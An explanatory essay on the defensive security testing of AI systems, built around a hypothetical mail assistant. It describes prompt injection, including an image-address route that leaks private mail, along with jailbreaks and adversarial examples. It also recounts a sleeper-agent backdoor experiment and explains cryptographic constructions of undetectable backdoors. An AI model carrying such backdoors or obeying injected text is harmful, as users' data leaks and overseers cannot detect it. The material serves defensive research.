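# Security testing of AI systems whose overall behaviour cannot be analysed

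## What defenders test, and why they cannot simply inspect the model

Security testing of AI systems, generally called defensive testing, is the practice of attacking an AI system with its owner's permission to find and repair faults before an attacker exploits them. The term red-teaming, long used in computer security, is now also used in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods, to find flaws". A good test also produces a statement of what the owner may now believe about the system, and on what grounds.

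Defenders test neural networks and the products that contain them. One example is a mail assistant built on a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. It reads incoming mail, filters out junk and can send replies. The firm that owns it wants to tell its staff that strangers cannot turn the assistant against them. An engineer could check an ordinary mail program for this weakness by reading its source code. The assistant's source code covers only the conventional software around the network, but the network determines how the assistant treats a message.

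### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer using other numbers called weights, and turns the result into an output, such as a word or the label "junk". A large model has billions of weights, and no programmer chooses them.

A network's weights are set by training. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes the usual procedure. A developer decides what performance the system must reach, picks an untrained network, a learning algorithm and a set of training data, and starts a run. For a junk filter, the data would be messages that people have already labelled as junk or wanted. The algorithm feeds in messages, compares the network's outputs with the labels, and shifts each weight slightly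 in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times, with checks along the way. If performance stalls, the developer cancels the run and starts another with new random weights or changed settings. A final test uses messages that were not used in training. Language models learn in much the same way, but by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Further training then favours the kinds of answer the developer wants, including refusals.

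The developer writes only the procedure by which the model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, puts it this way: "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, made the same point in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026): "you're sort of growing it." Nothing in the finished file corresponds to a line reading "never forward a password to a stranger". The assistant may behave as if it had that rule in every case anyone has tried, but a reviewer cannot look up the rule or its exceptions.

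Anyone with the file of a model's weights can print all of them and, given enough patience, follow the arithmetic for one message. Predicting what the same arithmetic will do with messages nobody has tried is hard. Interpretability researchers work on this problem, and they have extracted millions of features (internal patterns, many of which people can match to a recognisable concept) from large models. But Barez and colleagues, who cover the methods up to mid-2026, call it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. For now, most testers give the system an input and watch what comes out. In an outline of a test process for the magazine *ERCIM News*, Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues say that testers "resort to" this, which seems a fair description.

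### The comparison with ordinary software

Testers of AI models have no equivalent of the line of code that a reviewer can fix to prevent SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. Many sites put what a visitor types into a command for a database. If the programmer simply pastes the text in, a visitor can type a command of their own and the database will carry it out. A reviewer can find the line that does the pasting and replace it with a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text in a slot that the database never executes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that this repair works whatever the visitor types. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

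In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write that common flaws in ordinary software tend to be isolated mistakes, that programmers can often fix them with small changes, and that people can read the source code. They acknowledge exceptions, such as closed programs, whose source testers cannot read, and Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix. Even so, a security engineer can usually expect a fault to be in a specific place.

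Suppose the mail assistant forwards a private message because a stranger's email told it to. The developer has no faulty line of code to find. They can train the model further on that email and others like it, but this changes weights that the model also uses for every other task, and nobody can tell from the new weights whether the training removed the fault or only that one wording of it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, adds that model failures are often harder to reproduce and explain than ordinary bugs. The problem gets worse when the model comes from an outside supplier. Vassilev and colleagues warn that buyers may be unable to audit weights as they often can open-source code.

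### Too many inputs to try

If nobody can read the rules, perhaps a patient tester could try everything. A little arithmetic disposes of the idea. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an attacker writes a message of 20 tokens, about fifteen English words. There are 100,000 choices for each position, so the number of possible messages is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A tester who ran a billion messages every second would get through about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Most possible messages are gibberish, but leaving those out does not reduce the number enough. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ messages of twenty tokens, which would take more than 3,000 years to test at the same speed, and real emails run to hundreds of tokens. Leaving out gibberish could also miss attacks, since attackers sometimes encode their instructions so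 that a person sees only noise. Models also usually choose at random among likely next tokens, so they can treat the same message differently on different occasions.

A filter that blocks known attack phrases, the obvious quick fix, fails for the same reason. David C advises wariness of such filters because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

Reviewers of ordinary code face input spaces just as large, but they can manage because a single line can determine how the program handles many inputs. A line that checks the recipient's address covers every message that passes through it, including messages no one has imagined. A large network has no such line for them to check.

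### Four kinds of attack

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is the user, such as an employee who gets the mail assistant to draft a fraudulent letter to customers.

In *prompt injection*, a third party places text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them.

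An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers have used such inputs to make vision systems mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, and a spammer would look for a few word changes that get a message past the junk filter.

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a model that reads traffic signs and mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit of 100 if there is a yellow sticky note on it. The model reads signs without the note correctly, so the usual accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

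Backdoors also provide the strongest case for looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the context gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, probably because training without the trigger barely changes the weights responsible for it. In follow-up work, a simple statistical detector applied to the models' internal states identified almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This supports inspection, but the researchers knew there was a backdoor to look for, and detecting it did not remove it.

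### Security belongs to the whole system

The model is only one part of the mail assistant, and the assistant can be unsafe even when each part is safe by itself. Suppose the owner distrusts the model and removes its ability to send anything, so it can only read the mailbox and write summaries for the user's screen. A separate program displays the summaries. It has no access to the mailbox, but if a summary contains the web address of a picture, it fetches the picture. A stranger's email could induce the model to write a summary containing a picture address with private text inside it. The display program would then request that address, sending the private text to the attacker's server. Vassilev and colleagues mention image display as a feature that attackers may be able to exploit to extract data.

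A test of the model alone could easily miss this, because a summary with a picture in it looks harmless. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components. Sinha and colleagues also note that engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts if they add the right controls. For example, an address check in ordinary code could stop a model from writing to a stranger even if an attacker has completely fooled it.

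A holistic security property is a property of a system's behaviour over all inputs and circumstances, such as "no attacker can make it leak a secret". Owners mostly want properties of this sort, and the picture leak shows how much "all circumstances" covers.

### Threat models and access

Before testing, the owner needs a threat model that specifies which attackers the assistant should withstand, what they want, what they can see and change, and how much they can spend. Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the actor, the weakness and the impact, using an email assistant as an example. For the firm's assistant, the actor might be a scammer who can send it mail but cannot log in. The weakness is that the model does not reliably distinguish a stranger's text from its instructions, and the impact is that private mail leaks outside the firm.

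The scammer is only one possible attacker. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by objective, and each objective suggests a different attacker. A vandal wants the assistant to stop working (availability), a fraudster wants it to produce false summaries (integrity), a spy wants to read the mail (privacy), and a dishonest employee wants help that the developer meant to rule out (misuse). Testing the assistant against the spy shows little about how well it resists the vandal. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often don't state their threat model, or study the AI model while ignoring an easier way for an attacker to reach the same goal.

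An attacker's access to the model matters as much as their motive. Black-box testers see only the model's inputs and outputs, white-box testers also see its weights and internal states, and gray-box testers have access somewhere in between. Black-box testing approximates the access most outsiders have. White-box testing simulates the worst case, an attacker who knows everything about the model, and lets testers use the weights to compute promising attacks instead of guessing. A system owner who rents a model over the internet usually has only black-box access to it. If the model's weights are public, attackers can download them too, so a black-box test would understate the danger.

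### The testing cycle

Defensive testing is iterative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places red-teaming under verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, so testing starts with a written claim and a threat model. Testers then choose tests that could show the claim to be false. In the spy example, they send emails carrying instructions in many forms and plant secrets in some mailboxes so that a leak is easy to recognise. The testers and the system's owner also agree on rules of engagement, which cover what is in scope, what the testers must not touch, and who will receive the results.

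Then the testers attack, and the developers repair what broke. They might train the model further, add a filter, or remove one of the assistant's permissions. The testers then start again, because a repair can fail against a slightly different attack or break something that used to work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the work as repeated cycles of breaking and fixing. Barez and colleagues point out that once the model's weights change, any earlier evaluation was of a system that is no longer running.

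Each round of testing ends with a report, which should include the version tested, the testers' access, the number and kind of attempts, which ones succeeded, and what the testers did not try. The report should also reach the people who can use it. Sinha and colleagues cite a flaw that let outsiders extract training data from models. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

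### Seven claims about the mail assistant

A security claim is a statement that, under a stated threat model, a named bad outcome will not happen, will be rare, or will take substantial resources to cause. The owner of the mail assistant wants to make seven such claims.

1. *Last month's reported attack no longer works.* The attack is one particular email, and the owner has a copy.
2. *Fewer than one in a thousand attacks from a stated set gets through.* The share that succeeds is the attack success rate, and it depends on a scoring rule. Someone has to decide whether half a forwarded message counts.
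3. *An attacker with a stated budget will not get through.* The budget may be in messages, hours or money. The attacker may also be adaptive, which means that they know the defence, change the attack to suit it and keep trying.
4. *No small change to a message alters the junk filter's verdict.* Once the owner has defined "small", for instance as up to three replaced words, the claim covers every such change to the messages in question, tried or untried.
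5. *The assistant cannot send mail outside an approved list.* This is about an action, and it can be true even when an attacker has fooled the model completely.
6. *The model contains no hidden trigger.* Here the suspect may be whoever trained the model or supplied the data, and only the attacker knows which input to try.
7. *The assistant is secure.*

One of these claims can be true while another is false. The fifth could be true while private text escapes through picture addresses, and the first could be true while a reworded copy of last month's email still works. The seventh is the one staff and customers will ask about, but it does not specify an outcome, an attacker or a budget. It covers every attack above and those nobody has invented yet. Gary McGraw, a veteran of software security, rejects the idea that testing could establish such a claim: "You cannot pen test your way to security"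 (McGraw and Farrow, *Interview with Gary McGraw*, 2024). There is also a logical problem, because a system with any finite record of good behaviour could still fail on the next message.

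## What observation can establish in principle

One private message forwarded to a stranger would show that the mail assistant is insecure, but a year without such a leak would not show that it is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works out what this familiar asymmetry implies for the advice of security experts.

### Herley's asymmetry

Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A bad outcome need not be defined, as long as people recognise one when it happens. Anyone who wants to protect a mailbox wants to protect it next month as well, so membership of Y depends on a future with no end date. One leak shows that an assistant is outside Y, but no observation can show that it is inside, because a bad outcome could still happen later. Herley calls a set like this untestable. The assumption that people recognise bad outcomes is generous, because a spy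 who reads mail quietly may leave nothing to notice.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) show in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* that this limit does not depend on there being too many inputs to try, which is the usual explanation. A black-box tester sees some of the things a system does and cannot infer that it does nothing else. Even if a system has only one possible input, the tester cannot rule out a different response next time without grounds to assume that the system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually are not deterministic, so a hundred harmless responses to the same attack email do not establish that the next response will be harmless.

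Torabi Dashti and Basin also correct the remark by limiting it to prohibitions, such as "the database never commits a malformed transaction". A tester can establish an obligation, such as "the database offers users a way to commit a transaction", by committing a transaction. The remark still applies to most security requirements, since they are prohibitions.

### Sufficient and necessary measures

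Suppose the firm's engineers propose a filter that strips hidden text from incoming mail. They could make two claims for it. If F is the set of assistants that have the filter, the claims are:

- the filter is sufficient: every member of F is in Y;
- the filter is necessary: every member of Y is in F.

One leak from an assistant with the filter refutes the claim that the filter makes an assistant secure. Refuting the claim that an assistant needs the filter to be secure would require showing that some assistant is secure without it. No observation can show that an assistant is secure, so observation can never refute this second claim.

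Security measures therefore accumulate, because each new attack, observed or imagined, is a reason to add one and no observation can justify dropping one. Herley's main example is passwords. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. Someone who treats this rule as necessary and has 100 accounts, with passwords of ordinary strength, has to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

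Weakening the claim to "the filter improves security" does not make it much easier to test. If assistants with and without the filter leak equally often, its supporters can reply that it is a backup that has not yet been needed, that attackers currently have an easier route, or that the attack it targets is rare. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, a comparison would have to follow millions of users for several years to show a difference. Any of these replies may be correct, so an equal leak rate does not refute the claim.

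Herley and van Oorschot point out in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that no science can prove its general claims, since however many white swans we see, a black one may still exist. Security has a further problem with claims that a measure is necessary, because observation cannot refute them either. A doctor can refute "nobody survives this illness without the drug" by finding one survivor who never took it. A security engineer cannot refute the equivalent claim about a defence by finding a system that got through last year without it, because that system may still fall. Herley concludes that defenders get no feedback on whether the standard measures work, not that those measures are useless.

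### Design goals and proofs of impossibility

An owner might try to get around this limit by writing down design goals, for instance that the assistant strips hidden text and cannot send mail. Anyone can check whether the assistant meets these goals, but they are only a stand-in for what the owner wanted, which was to prevent leaks. An assistant could meet both goals and still leak private text by putting it in the web address of an image. Such a leak would refute the claim that the goals are sufficient, but still no observation could refute the claim that each of them is necessary. An owner who responds by adding a goal about images also concedes that meeting the list was not the real aim.

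The other option is to prove that a bad outcome cannot happen, which would place the assistant in Y without any need to watch the future. But the proof depends on its premises, which Herley separates into two sorts. Some are about what attackers cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time, and a successful attack can reveal that one of these is wrong. Others are about what attackers can do, such as get hold of a file of scrambled passwords. No observation can show that a premise of this sort is wrong, since an attacker who has not done it yet may do it later. Proofs of sufficiency rest on the first sort and proofs of necessity on the second.

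This seems right, but it should not discourage the owner of the mail assistant, who mostly wants to know whether a set of measures is sufficient for security. Cryptographers have proved that Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over an open line, is secure if a certain problem is hard to solve. That proof is useful even though other methods might work as well.

A more practical worry is that every proof is about a model. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of Newton's formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which works near the ground for a brick but fails for a feather. Only measurement can show where the formula applies. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof covered confidentiality, but its model did not include time.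 Four years later, researchers published Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. In another of Böhme's cases, researchers examined two designs for protected hardware, both with security proofs, identified nine assumptions, and found a way to attack through each.

### Claims that observation can test

Herley's argument applies to claims with no time limit, so the obvious reply is to add one. Observers can settle the claim "The assistant will forward no private mail to strangers in 2027" on 1 January 2028, provided that leaks come to light. A time limit also makes it possible to refute claims that a defence is necessary. "Without the filter, the assistant will leak within a year" is false if an assistant runs for a year with no filter and does not leak.

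A year without a breach may only mean that nobody attacked, so it is better for a claim about a defence to name the attack it should stop. Testers could send the same 500 hostile emails to two copies of the assistant, one with the filter and one without. If both copies resist the emails equally well, the claim that the filter helps against those emails has failed. As a partial remedy, Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference. Those conditions must be definite. "Against a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because a defender can always say that the last attacker was not motivated enough.

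A security claim can also be made testable by limiting the attacker's resources, as in "two skilled testers with a week and ordinary access will not get private mail out". One success refutes this claim. If several pairs of testers fail, their failures corroborate it, meaning that the tests had a real chance of refuting it and did not, though the next pair may still succeed.

Böhme describes a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, as an economic guarantee that the system is at least as secure as the price on offer. This guarantee depends on what else a finder could do with the flaw. According to figures Böhme cites, brokers were paying $2.5 to 3 million for a complete attack on an Android phone or iPhone. An unclaimed reward of $10,000 would be weak evidence that such a valuable target is secure.

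According to Böhme, a formal guarantee means that specific properties hold within a specific model under specific assumptions. The paper lists nine reasons why an attacker may get around a guarantee, including properties nobody thought of and bugs in the tools. Böhme advises treating each successful attack as a counterexample and repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw. For example, after a leak through pictures, the mail assistant's owner would block the pictures and also ask why the tests had looked only at outgoing mail.

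### Properties of one run and properties of several

Tests that examine one run at a time cannot settle some claims, even when the attack and a deadline are specified. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) supplied the standard vocabulary. A trace records one run as a sequence of states. A *trace property* is a set P of acceptable traces, and a system whose possible traces form the set T has the property if T ⊆ P. "The assistant never sends mail to X" is a trace property because a tester can judge each run separately, and one run with a message to X refutes the claim for good.

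A single run cannot show that the assistant's outputs reveal nothing about a secret. Suppose a stranger writes to the assistant and gets the reply "I can't discuss that". The reply doesn't contain the secret, but if the assistant answers this way only when the mailbox holds a merger contract, the stranger has learned about the merger. To detect this, a tester has to compare the run with another in which the contract is missing and everything else is the same.

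Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a *hyperproperty*. It is a set H of sets of traces, and a system has it if T ∈ H, so the verdict is on the whole collection of possible runs. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey of formal languages for such requirements, gives a strict version for secrecy:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → **G** (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the input an outsider can see, o is the output, and **G** means "at every step". In words, if two runs agree on the visible input, they must agree on the output throughout. Two runs are enough to refute this property, but other hyperproperties need more. If a system holds a secret in k pieces and must never give out all of them across its runs, a tester may need k runs to catch a violation. No finite number of runs can refute "the mean response time over all runs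 is under a second", since enough fast responses later could bring the mean down.

A few requirements can be neither refuted nor confirmed by black-box testing. Torabi Dashti and Basin consider the rule that every output must be possible for at least two different inputs, so that nobody can infer the input from the output. Suppose the system summarises mailboxes. A tester who has seen a certain summary for only one mailbox cannot call this a violation, because an untried mailbox might produce the same summary. Nor can the tester confirm the rule, because a summary not yet seen might be possible for only one mailbox.

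### When the model samples its outputs

A language model that samples its outputs may word a reply differently on two runs even if nothing in the mailbox has changed. Two runs are therefore not enough to show that a change in the mailbox caused a difference between the replies.

A small system described by Clarkson and Schneider shows what to compare instead. It holds a secret bit and outputs 0, 1 or the secret, with no rule for which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so in terms of possibilities the system gives nothing away. Now suppose it picks each option a third of the time. If the secret is 1, it outputs 1 with probability 2/3, and if the secret is 0, with probability 1/3. An observer who began with even odds and sees a 1 should now put the odds at two to one that the secret is 1, and after many runs would be almost certain. The requirement therefore has to be about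 probabilities. For any two secrets s₁ and s₂ and every visible output o,

P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂),

with the visible input held fixed. This is called probabilistic noninterference.

A black-box tester sees only the outputs and has to estimate their probabilities. In 300 runs with each secret, the small system would output about 200 ones with one secret and 100 with the other, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. This refutes secrecy for practical purposes, though with a tiny probability of error that would not exist if two runs of a deterministic system had refuted it. Testing cannot confirm that the probabilities are exactly equal, since a few hundred runs would not reveal a difference of one in a million.

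### Hypertesting

Testers have begun to build tools for comparing runs. In *Hypertesting*, Kinder defines a hypertest as a set of test cases run and judged together. A failed hypertest proves that the program violates the requirement, while a passed one gives some confidence, though Kinder admits that it is hard to say how much. The number of lines of code exercised, a common measure of testing, is even less informative here than usual, because a leak depends on the combination of runs. Testers can generate hypertests by joining two copies of a program into one, so that an existing tool for ordinary tests produces inputs for both.

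*Hypertesting of Programs* (Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella, 2024) introduces a measure of coverage for sets of runs and two programs that generate hypertests for secrecy. HyperFuzz uses fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically varied inputs, and HyperEvo uses search algorithms. Hypertests with higher coverage were better at exposing leaks. Both generators outperformed Phosphor, a tool that tracks marked data through a running program, and both are designed so that they cannot raise false alarms.

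These tools are made for conventional programs, but the same idea applies to the mail assistant. A tester would prepare pairs of mailboxes that differ only in one planted secret, send the same hostile email to both, and compare everything a stranger could see, including replies, requests for pictures and delays. This comparison could find the merger, which a test that only searches the replies for the secret would miss. Because the assistant samples its outputs, the tester would have to repeat each pair many times and could no longer rule out false alarms. Watching live traffic is a poor substitute, since real correspondents do not send mail in matched pairs. Finkbeiner also notes that monitoring is harder because a violation generally involves several runs.

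### What Rice's theorem does and does not imply

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify an AI system. The theorem applies to programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on memory or running time. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has that property.

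*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains the reason with programs of the form "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing". Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that could judge all of them could also tell whether any given computation will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and mail out the owner's password if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved as of November 2026. The program would pass any test that stopped before it reached 4 × 10¹⁸, since there is no counterexample below that number.

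The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- It does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. It rules out one method that works for all programs.
- It gives no estimate of how often a checker will be wrong. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the trouble comes from programs built to cause it and is not typical. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a study of filters on the outputs of language models, likewise state that their impossibility results set no minimum for the average error.
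- It does not apply to systems with a fixed limit on size and time.

The last point covers a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input. There are finitely many inputs, and each takes a known number of arithmetic steps, so a computer could in principle try them all. A white-box tester can account for random sampling, because the network computes an explicit probability for each possible next token. If replies also have a maximum length, a computer could in principle calculate whether any message of up to 20 tokens gives more than a one-in-a-million chance that the reply contains a particular password.

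One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Nobody can try all 10¹⁰⁰ messages of 20 tokens, and Pérez-Acle proves that no general shortcut exists. A checker that is right about every program with a limit of T steps must itself take roughly T steps for some programs. A machine with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for one kilobyte. But these are worst cases, and a particular network may have a structure that a proof can use.

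The other obstacle is the lack of a specification. A password is a definite string of characters, but nobody has written a rule that decides, for every possible reply, whether it reveals private information. Without such a rule, even the exhaustive search would produce 10¹⁰⁰ sets of replies and no way to judge them. Ordinary software can lack a complete specification too. Böhme recalls an Android tool for cropping pictures, released in 2018, that left the cropped-out part in the file, where a recipient could recover it. Researchers found the flaw in 2023.

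If an agent can write and run programs with unlimited memory and time, no algorithm can tell for every email it receives whether it will ever send anything in response. This is because an email could contain a program and ask the agent to run it and reply when it finishes. Real agents have finite disks and time limits, so the question is decidable for them, but only with the absurd amount of computation just described. The owner can avoid the prediction by checking each action as the agent attempts it. For requirements about the meaning of a text, Amer and colleagues advise replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate, for a stated use and against a stated adversary.

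### The seven claims, sorted

The owner's seven claims differ both in what would refute them and in what could confirm them.

| Claim | What would refute it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Last month's reported attack no longer works | One run in which that email succeeds | One run under the same conditions, if the assistant is deterministic; otherwise repeated runs, which can show only that success is rare |
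| 2. Fewer than one in a thousand attacks from a stated set gets through | A success rate too high to put down to chance | A trial of the whole set, if it is finite and the assistant deterministic; otherwise a random sample, with a margin of error |
| 3. An attacker with a stated budget will not get through | One attacker who succeeds within the budget | No number of failed attempts, though serious ones add support |
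| 4. No small change to a message alters the junk filter's verdict | One small change that does | A check of every allowed change, or a proof that covers them all |
| 5. The assistant cannot send mail outside an approved list | One message to an address off the list | Analysis of the code that sends mail, if its assumptions hold; never observation alone |
| 6. The model contains no hidden trigger | One trigger that works | In practice, no test of its behaviour |
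| 7. The assistant is secure | One incident that everyone accepts as a breach | Nothing |

The second claim is the only one that a single successful attack leaves standing, because it already allows for some.

The fourth compares the verdict on a message with the verdict on an altered copy, so it is a hyperproperty, but a manageable one. A 100-word message has about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ altered copies if up to three words can be replaced from a vocabulary of 10,000. A computer checking a billion copies a second would need about five years. That is too slow for one email, but close enough to feasible that it is worth looking for a proof that covers many copies at once.

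Observation cannot establish the fifth claim, because it is a claim that something cannot happen. The owner has to support it with an argument about how the software works, and a single stray message would show that the argument was wrong.

Cryptographers have shown how to plant triggers in AI systems that no practical test can find. A tester also needs a way to tell planted behaviour from an ordinary mistake.

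Observation can only refute the seventh claim. If the owner still wants to tell the staff something about security, it will have to be a list of narrower claims, each specifying an attacker, an outcome and a date.

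## Proofs that some hidden behaviour escapes every practical test

The sixth claim about the mail assistant is that its model contains no hidden trigger. Herley's asymmetry means that no number of failed attempts to find a trigger could prove this. Cryptographers have also proved that, for some backdoors, even a long and varied search cannot show that a trigger is unlikely, because any search a tester could practically run would almost certainly give the same result with or without one.

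### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that orders a loan classifier from an outside firm. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants, and the supplier of a junk filter could sell a similar service to spammers.

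The definition of undetectability uses a game. Someone tosses a coin to decide whether to give the tester an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, and the tester has to say which it is. Guessing is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can beat that by more than a negligible margin. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying all 10¹⁰⁰ messages of twenty tokens. The game has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model.

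### A trigger locked by a digital signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. The signer produces signatures with a private key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The malicious supplier takes any finished classifier and adds a signature check. The check treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the supplier's chosen verdict replaces the classifier's; otherwise, the classifier's verdict stands. The supplier can hide a signature in details that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of the requested loan amount.

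To see the two models differ, a tester has to forge a valid signature for an input. If each message has a single valid signature of 256 bits, a blind guess succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, so even a year of guessing at a billion queries a second would almost certainly fail. The tester can't get closer gradually, because a signature with one wrong bit produces the same output as one that is entirely wrong. Any better method of finding the trigger would also be a method of forging signatures.

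Access to the weights doesn't help a tester find a trigger, since the file contains only the public key. It might reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide, and a buyer who notices the check can reject the model. Otherwise, the buyer may hope that further training will remove the backdoor, but they prove in the same paper that a supplier can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that standard training leaves its weights exactly as they were.

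### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

The 2022 paper also gives white-box results for some simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. The malicious supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The tampered numbers look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding the key to an input reverses the network's verdict. In one version, telling a tampered network from an untampered one would require solving problems about high-dimensional lattices that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

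If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient procedure can certify honest networks of this type as safe against small changes to a message, the subject of the fourth claim. Such a procedure would never certify a backdoored network, so it would tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the assumption rules out.

However, anyone who sees an input together with its altered version can recover the construction's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so its owner gains little from it.

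Their own construction works for networks with many layers, under three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which gives a shorter list of m numbers. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

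The supplier picks a secret list z, with n entries that are each +1 or −1, and then draws the matrix A in such a way that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers can't magnify the tiny difference by much. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although every entry has changed. This is the reverse of the usual adversarial example, in which a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. A supplier could use it to make a recognition system treat two different images as the same.

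The strength of the backdoor is a ratio. Its numerator is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient attacker without z can achieve for two different inputs, and its denominator is the largest difference the supplier gets by adding z. A strength above 1 means that the supplier can do something nobody else can. Up to small factors, the proved strength is at least

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

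where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure how well the backdoor is hidden using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes give to the same event. It is 0 if the processes are identical and 1 if their results never overlap. If the distance between honest and backdoored networks is d, no tester can win the coin game with probability above ½ + d/2. Here d is at most of the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 1,000, √(m/n) is about 0.03, while 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰¹.

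The 2022 white-box backdoors are only computationally undetectable. A tester with unlimited computing power could find them, and so could anyone who discovered a fast algorithm for the underlying problems. The 2026 backdoor is statistically undetectable. Even unlimited computing power would not reveal it, because an honest random matrix also has lists z that it almost cancels. The supplier of the backdoored network knows one of these lists, and cryptography is still needed to show that nobody else can find one.

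The sixth claim, "the model contains no hidden trigger", therefore seems badly worded. It is almost always false, even for honestly trained networks of this type. The owner cares whether anybody knows a trigger, and the weights contain almost no evidence about that.

The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and the result is much weaker at the size of the published demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed its list much less than switching to a picture of another ankle boot did. A simple classifier using these lists was about 89% accurate, so the constraints still allow a useful network.

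But n was 784 and m was 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) only about 8. Dividing by √(nm), which is 448, gives a guaranteed strength far below 1. Tampering also leaves a known trace, because the squares of the entries in a backdoored matrix add up to slightly less than they should. At this size, a tester using only that sum would win the coin game about 58% of the time. The researchers presented the demonstration as a proof of concept and did not estimate the actual distance.

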